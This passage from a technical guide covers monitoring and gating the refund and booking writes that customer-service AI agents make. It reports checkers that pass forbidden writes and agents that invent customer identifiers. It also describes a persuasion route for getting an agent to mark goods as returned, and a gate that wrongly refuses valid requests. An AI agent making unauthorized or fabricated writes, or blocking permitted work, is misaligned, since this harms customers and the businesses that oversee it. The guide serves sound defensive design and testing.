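If the server crashes after step 2, the refund stays pending. A scheduled program can later query the payment company for the outcome of the refund request with that key.

*Reconciliation* is the regular comparison of the two sets of records, entry by entry. Here is an invented day with four refunds:

| Refund | Shop's records | Payment company's records | Likely cause |
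|---|---|---|---|
| A | 127 | 127 | None, they match |
| B | 80 | – | The payment failed after the shop marked it as paid |
| C | – | 80 | The shop paid but did not save the record |
| D | 50 | 50 and 50 | A retry paid twice |

A comparison of daily totals would show only the 50-dollar difference from refund D, because B and C offset each other. A travel company needs the same comparison with the airline's system, where a reservation that the company's database lists as cancelled may still be active.

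Reversing an error is another write, with the same risks. It needs its own idempotency key, or a retry will apply the reversal twice. It should add a correcting entry and keep the original, so that a later audit can trace what happened. Some errors cannot be undone this way. The shop can remove 80 dollars of unspent gift-card credit, but not credit the customer has already used, and an airline may have already resold the seat from a booking that an agent wrongly cancelled. Barke and Murali therefore separate violations that an agent can still repair from those that need a person.

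Published descriptions of agents cover logging far more often than recovery from errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and public documents. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, independent checks of the result in 4, and a way to recover from a wrong action in 2. Companies may have recovery procedures that they don't publish, so these counts don't show how rare such procedures are, but builders will find few published designs to copy.

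### What a signed payment mandate proves

When an agent buys something, the merchant and the bank need evidence that the customer authorised it. Version 0.2 of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a specification for purchases by agents, provides this evidence through *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed digital records. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

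If the customer is present, the process works like this:

1. The merchant signs the contents of the checkout, and the agent prepares the two mandates for it.
2. The customer sees the purchase on a trusted screen, which no language model may control, and signs.
3. Each mandate contains a *hash* of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the hash with ordinary code.

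If the customer will be absent, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The verifiers check that the purchase stays within the limits. PayPal, describing an earlier version, gives budget, product category and timing as examples of these limits.

A valid mandate therefore proves that the customer authorized the agent to pay for a particular merchant's checkout, or for any checkout within set limits. This helps a monitor because a program can check the customer's consent without reading the conversation. In AP2, the mandates and matching receipts are also meant to serve as evidence in a dispute.

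A mandate does not prove that the customer owes the money. Suppose an agent pays an invoice for 127 dollars that the customer's assistant already paid last week. The signature is valid, the payee is right and the amount is within the limit. Only the customer's payment history shows that the debt no longer exists. The price could also be wrong, since AP2 makes the merchant responsible for pricing and discounts. For a refund, the customer's consent is rarely hard to establish. The customer on order 4821 clearly wants the 127 dollars, but the shop still has to find out whether the goods came back.

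The protocol also forbids an agent from presenting the same advance permission again unless the first purchase was rejected. Because this rule applies to the agent, a payment company would be wise to keep its own list of used permissions.

### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Most of these measures are older than language models. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that military security mainly meant keeping secrets, while businesses most needed to prevent fraud and error in their records. They based their model for business security on accounting practice.

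Its first principle is the *well-formed transaction*. Users can change important data only through approved programs that take the records from one valid state to another, as double-entry bookkeeping requires every entry to have a matching one. The locked refund procedure above is one such program. Clark and Wilson also require these programs to either convert outside input into valid data or reject it. For a refund desk, outside input includes everything the customer types and every argument the agent fills in.

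The second principle is *separation of duty*. Clark and Wilson divide a purchase into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the invoice and authorising the payment, and they want different people to do these. It is easy to build an agent that violates this principle. If the agent that issues refunds also has a tool for setting `return_status` to "received", a persuasive customer can get it to change the field and then request the refund, which the gate will approve. Only the warehouse should be able to write that field.

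The model also requires *integrity verification procedures*, which periodically confirm that the records are valid. In accounting, this is the audit, where someone checks that the books balance and agree with the outside world. Reconciliation with the payment company covers part of this, but it only compares one set of records with another.

These checks still miss errors in the records themselves. Suppose a warehouse worker receives the parcel for order 4812 and types 4821 by mistake. The return status of order 4821 now reads "received", although that customer still has the goods. The gate approves the refund, the transaction pays it exactly once, and the read-back and the payment company's records both show 127 dollars. Every check passes because each relies on the wrong entry or on something that follows from it.

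Clark and Wilson recognised that a computer usually cannot observe the physical world, and relied on separate people and physical counts to keep the records accurate. In this case, the shop might find the error at its next stock count, when the goods from order 4821 are missing from the shelf. Or it might hear from the customer on order 4812, who sent the parcel back and is still waiting for a refund.

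## Deciding how strict to be, and testing the monitor

A stricter monitor stops more wrong refunds, but it also delays or refuses more correct ones. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the agent is wrong.

### When a refund is worth a review

Suppose an employee earns 30 dollars an hour, takes 12 minutes to review a refund, and always catches an error. Each review then costs 6 dollars. (*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, prices review the same way, as time multiplied by hourly pay.) If e is the chance that a 127-dollar refund is wrong, paying it without review loses 127 × e dollars on average. Review is cheaper when

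e > 6 / 127 ≈ 4.7%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that, if the estimates of e are accurate, the average cost is lowest only when the threshold equals the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. This threshold is 60% for a $10 refund and 0.3% for a $2,000 one, so a single threshold would be wrong for most refunds.

Reviewers miss some errors, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a term for these. If 1% of reviewed refunds are still wrong, the threshold for the 127-dollar refund rises to 5.7%.

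The loss can also be smaller than the amount. If the shop issues the 127 dollars as gift-card credit and can take back nine out of ten wrong credits before the customer spends them, the average loss from a wrong credit is about 13 dollars. The threshold is then about 47%.

The hard part is estimating e, and a language model's own confidence is an unreliable guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded outcomes, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases on. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Mixtral 8x7B's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 97%, while the models' actual averages were between 75% and 80%. A refund checker with that bias would estimate a 3% chance of error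 and skip the review, even though the true chance was at least 20%.

Telling a model the costs helped only partly. When an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice in 65% of cases. This rose to 76% when the prompt stated the costs, and to 87% when the model also reasoned for longer. These models are well behind the current ones, but a program can make this comparison without error, whichever model is used. The shop can estimate e from past refunds that people have checked.

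### What a flag means when errors are rare

One such estimate is the monitor's precision, the chance that a refund it flags is actually wrong. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are.

In Mohammadi's refund-desk test, the judge that read only the request and reply flagged 61.3% of all faulty runs and 33% of correct ones. Three quarters of the runs in that test were faulty. Now suppose a shop makes 10,000 refunds and 5% are wrong:

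- Of the 500 wrong refunds, the judge flags about 307.
- Of the 9,500 correct refunds, it flags 3,135.
- The share of flags that are right is 307 / 3,442, or about 9%.

If used as a gate, this judge would refuse a third of the customers who deserve a refund. But it could still choose refunds for a person to review, because 9% of the refunds it flags are wrong, which is above the 4.7% threshold. Among the refunds it doesn't flag, 2.9% are wrong, which is below it. The table shows the cost of several options if every refund is 127 dollars and a review always catches a wrong refund.

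| What the shop reviews | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | 500 | $63,500 |
| Everything | 10,000 | $60,000 | 0 | $60,000 |
| A random 33% | 3,300 | $19,800 | 335 | $62,345 |
| Flags from the reply-only judge | 3,442 | $20,652 | 193 | $45,163 |
| Flags from a judge with 85.7% recall and 3.6% false alarms | 771 | $4,626 | 71 | $13,643 |

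The last row uses the recall of Mohammadi's step-checking judge and the highest false-alarm rate compatible with its 100 correct runs.

The reply-only judge's saving depends on which errors the agent makes and how often. The judge has zero paired discrimination on faults that leave the reply unchanged, so if the agent made only those, the judge's flags would be no better than a random selection. If only 1% of refunds were wrong, just 1.8% of the judge's flags would be right, and reviewing them would cost more than it saved.

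These totals assume that the shop has enough reviewers and that they stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows in a simulation that if reviewers tire, sending them every case can be less safe than sending them only some. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) also warns of overloaded queues and of people who trust the automated recommendation too readily.

When reviewers can't handle every flag, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking cases by the chance of an error, its impact, the cost of the review, and whether a reviewer could act on it. A dispute over an empty box with no photograph or recorded weight may have a high chance of error, but a reviewer may have no way to settle it. Reviewing a refund with an ambiguous confirmation is a better use of the same 12 minutes because the reviewer can ask the customer.

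### Concentrating checks on writes

A company can also save effort by checking only some of the agent's steps, such as writes. Cuadron and colleagues found that writes made up 14% to 18% of steps in airline and retail runs, so checking before each write interrupts about one step in six.

They compared the number of reads and writes in each run with the number in a correct run of the same task to see which steps mattered. Their regression table shows that each extra or missing write cut the odds of success by up to 96% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks (the paper's abstract swaps these two figures). An extra or missing read cut the odds by 1% to 19%. Part of this difference arises because runs were scored on the final state of the database, which a read cannot change. The result supports checking writes, but it doesn't show that a skipped lookup or an unauthorized look at a customer's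 profile is harmless.

The SABER safeguard has three parts. Before each write, a second model describes the pending call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The agent also receives a short reminder of the relevant rules, and the system condenses the earlier conversation. The table gives success rates on corrected τ-bench tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Airline, without | Airline, with SABER | Retail, without | Retail, with SABER |
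|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest agent gained most, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse on retail tasks. Adding more checks did not always help. For Qwen, the reminder and the confirmation each raised success on the airline tasks by about 10 points, and together by about 20. On the retail tasks, either one alone brought success to about 81%, but the two together reached only 78%. Cuadron and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges, so the small differences may be due to chance.

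A customer who is asked to confirm can catch a wrong flight or address, but the shop still needs a gate that blocks forbidden writes, such as the refund on order 4821.

### When blocked agents still fail

A gate can stop a wrong write without getting the customer's request done. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured both outcomes. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model worked in three ways:

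- The agent acted alone.
- The same model also planned each step and checked each action before it ran.
- The checker also had the company's safety rules.

Running every combination three times produced 2,970 episodes. A program searched each episode for three violations: acting before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented identifiers. An episode counted as a *safe success* if it reached the correct final database with no violation.

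| Model and setup | Airline success | Airline safe success | Retail success | Retail safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 22.7% | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| with checker | 25.3% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| with checker and rules | 23.3% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B alone | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| with checker | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| with checker and rules | 25.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

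Overall success barely changed, and safe success stayed close to zero except for a small gain with GLM-4-9B. The extra planning and checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 (tokens are the units of text that models process and companies pay for).

Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant retail calls, yet 93.7% of that model's retail episodes contained an invented identifier. The checker's prompt may explain part of this contradiction, because it required approval of every call that searched for data. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to share personal details, and the agent searched for "John Doe" with postcode 12345 and got back an account. A checker that followed the prompt would have approved that search.

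Sah and colleagues suggest a program that rejects any identifier missing from earlier tool results. For the first lookup, it would also have to accept names and numbers that the customer typed. The near-zero rates need some caution, since the only cross-check on the labelling program came from GPT-OSS-20B itself.

The agents in the paper usually failed whether or not the checker intervened. Episodes with no rejection and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for episodes with only a rejection. This suggests a simpler explanation than the paper's conclusion that agents rarely recover after a block. Episodes with both a rejection and a tool error did much worse, at 7.7%.

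The "horizon" in the paper's subtitle is the maximum number of turns, so the study does not show what happens as tasks get longer. Checks did delay success, however. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0% of airline tasks alone and 9.3% with the checker and rules. By turn 15 the gap had almost closed. A company that cuts conversations off early would therefore lose more completed tasks to the same checker. In a separate retail test, raising the limit from 30 to as many as 80 turns brought no further gain, but this is weak evidence because success there was only about 5%, compared with 21% in the main runs.

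### A gate that refused valid requests

The episodes that Im used to test judges came from an experiment on gates. Before each write, GPT-4.1 mini checked the proposed call against the policy and a shortened version of the conversation. The four conditions were:

1. No gate.
2. The checker's objections go into a log, and the write proceeds.
3. The agent gets the objection and up to two chances to revise, after which its last version proceeds.
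4. The same, but if the last version also fails, the gate blocks it and hands the episode to a person.

The table compares the first and last conditions, counting only matched pairs of episodes whose outcomes differed. A "right decision" means the agent made a write if the task called for one and made none otherwise.

| Tasks and agent | Forbidden write only without gate | Forbidden write only with gate | Right decision only without gate | Right decision only with gate |
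|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 21 | 14 |
| Airline, GPT-4.1 mini | 11 | 4 | 21 | 20 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Retail, GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 2 | 19 | 10 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The clearest tendency was toward harm, with GPT-4.1 on retail tasks. There were hardly any forbidden writes to prevent in those tasks, and the gate turned 17 right decisions into wrong ones while correcting 4 wrong ones.

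Im traced two of the retail failures to evidence that never reached the checker. In the first, the status of a pending order was past the checker's 800-character limit. The checker rejected a valid change to that order five times, mostly because the status "is not confirmed by the conversation", and the episode ended without the change.

In the second, the customer wanted a valid cancellation and return. The checker normally received the last 20 messages, but five long tool results pushed the total past 6,000 characters, so the program kept only the last eight messages. This removed the step in which the agent had authenticated the customer, so the checker objected that nobody had done so. After three rejections, the agent gave up. The log showed a completed episode with no block, so a count of blocks would have missed this failure.

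About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of airline results, which is consistent with the worse outcome in retail. However, Im did not fix the defect and rerun the test, so we don't know how much of the losses the defect caused.

The gate refused valid requests because evidence was lost, but those two cases do not explain why forbidden writes got through. In the blocking condition, a write could run only if the checker approved it. The checker was the same small model that, as a judge, had passed nearly all the forbidden writes that people confirmed. The gate sent only 15 episodes to a person. A stronger checker with complete evidence might have done better.

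The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The 540 episodes without a gate came from only 90 tasks, and the 95% interval for their forbidden-write rate runs from 6.1% to 16.5%, about as wide as 140 independent episodes would give.

### What to do when a check fails or cannot run

A check can find a violation, or it can be inconclusive because a field is missing or a service is down. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes checks that return "pass", "fail" or "unknown". When a check breaks, *LEANGUARD* blocks the call (*fail-closed*), while the gates of Reddy and colleagues let it through (*fail-open*). *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends calculating the compliance rate only from checks that ran, so that a check that never ran counts as neither a compliant action nor a violation.

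After a "fail" or an "unknown", the shop has four choices.

**Allowing the write and checking it later** suits small amounts that the shop can recover. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action reversible if the system can restore the previous state on its own. By that definition, unspent gift-card credit is reversible, and a card refund generally is not, because getting the money back depends on the bank or the customer. The shop should also cap the total per customer, or someone could make many small claims while the check is down.

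**Blocking the write** makes sense when current records show that a refund breaks a firm rule, because a reviewer would have nothing to add. Blocking on suspicion alone is expensive. If refusing a correct refund costs the shop 20 dollars in complaints and lost goodwill, and e is the probability that the refund is wrong, blocking costs 20 × (1 − e) dollars on average, compared with 6 for a review and 127 × e for paying. The cheapest choice is to pay when e is below 4.7%, review when it is between 4.7% and 70%, and block above 70%. A flag that is right 9% of the time therefore justifies a review but is far below the threshold for a block.

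**Asking the agent for evidence** should come first whenever a tool can supply the missing fact, because a lookup takes little time or compute. The number of attempts should be limited, with the request going to a person after the second failure. In Sah and colleagues' test, the checker rejected three proposals in a row in 28 episodes, giving the same reason each time, and only one of those episodes succeeded. Their system then let the last proposal through. This made little difference to their results, but a shop that copied it would issue a forbidden refund whenever an agent asked often enough.

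**Handing the decision to a person** is the right choice for large or irreversible writes when the evidence is missing or contradictory. That person needs the authority to decide. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a junior underwriter whose account can make a payout they have no authority to approve. The gate should run again after the approval.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* registers each action as reversible, compensable (the company can make up for it) or irreversible, and lets that label set the strictness. The same doubt may call only for monitoring when an action is reversible and for a person's decision when it is not. For a shop, and for a bank in the last column, the choices might look like this:

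| What happened | 8-dollar gift-card credit | 127-dollar card refund | 2,000-dollar transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records show a broken rule | Block | Block | Block |
| A fact is missing, but a tool can supply it | Ask for the lookup | Ask for the lookup | Ask for the lookup |
| The check cannot run | Allow, check later | Hold and retry, then a person | Hold and retry, then a person |
| The evidence is ambiguous | Allow, unless an error is very likely | A person, if e exceeds 4.7% | A person, if e exceeds 0.3% |

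Holding writes can also slow the system and leave actions unresolved. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested agents' tool calls under ten kinds of fault on a single machine. Fail-closed setups blocked the unauthorized actions in the test, and the simplest of them was no slower than failing open. The full system, which required evidence before it marked an action as complete, handled about a seventh as many operations. It also left actions unresolved when it could not write the evidence. A refund desk may handle few enough writes for the slowdown to be acceptable, but someone has to clear the unresolved cases.

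### A test procedure

The order matters here, because the later tests use the records from the earlier ones.

1. **Log every write**, including the ones the agent proposed and then dropped. Each entry should contain the arguments, the exact text or records that the check received, the verdict and the reason. Without the dropped proposals, a case like Im's second one leaves no trace.

2. **Replay writes that people have confirmed as correct**, and count how many the monitor blocks. The test has to restore the records as they were just before each write. Otherwise the gate will find that the shop has already paid the refund, and will rightly reject it.

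3. **Inject faults, and pair each faulty run with the correct run it came from.** For the refund desk, one fault could change the return status to "not_shipped" and another could raise the amount. The result to report is the paired discrimination. The tests themselves need testing too. *VerifierBench* (2026) damages the checker on purpose, for example by removing a required check or making it accept everything, and sees whether the test cases notice. If a builder deletes the "already flown" line from the airline's cancellation gate and every test still passes, the set has no booking that covers it.

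4. **Audit each rule separately.** An overall gain can hide a bad rule, like the bag gate that was wrong in 40 of 42 cases. Someone should read a sample of each rule's blocks and decide whether they were right.

5. **Test with shortened, missing and outdated records.** *Testing Agentic Service Systems* also suggests injecting expired credentials, late approvals and duplicate requests. When the deciding fact is absent, the monitor should return "unknown" and name the missing field.

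6. **Measure task success as well as blocks.** The same tasks should run with and without the monitor, and the results should separate safe successes, successes with a violation, and failures. A gate that blocks everything prevents every forbidden write, and only the success rate reveals the problem.

7. **Repeat the tests when the model, the policy or the software changes.** After the update to the serving software, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave the same decision as before on only 289 of 400 runs. A larger model from the same family can also be much more or less willing to act. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, the small Qwen3.5 model became more likely to act than to ask for help once its accuracy passed 56%, and the large one only at 81%.

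### How many correct writes to replay

The 3.6% limit for Mohammadi's step-checking judge, which raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, is the upper end of a 95% interval. For n correct writes without a false alarm, that limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7 / n.

The formula gives the number of correct writes that the monitor must pass without a single false alarm:

| Claimed false-alarm rate | Correct writes needed |
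|---|---|
| At most 5% | 72 |
| At most 3.6% | about 100 |
| At most 1% | 368 |
| At most 0.5% | 736 |
| At most 0.1% | 3,688 |

One false alarm raises the requirement for a 1% claim from 368 writes to 555.

The writes must also be independent of each other. Replaying ten orders 37 times each gives 370 results, but it mostly tests the same ten situations. A shop learns more by testing 368 different orders that cover its usual products, payment methods and reasons for return. If the shop makes 9,500 correct refunds a month, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate still stops 95 of them.
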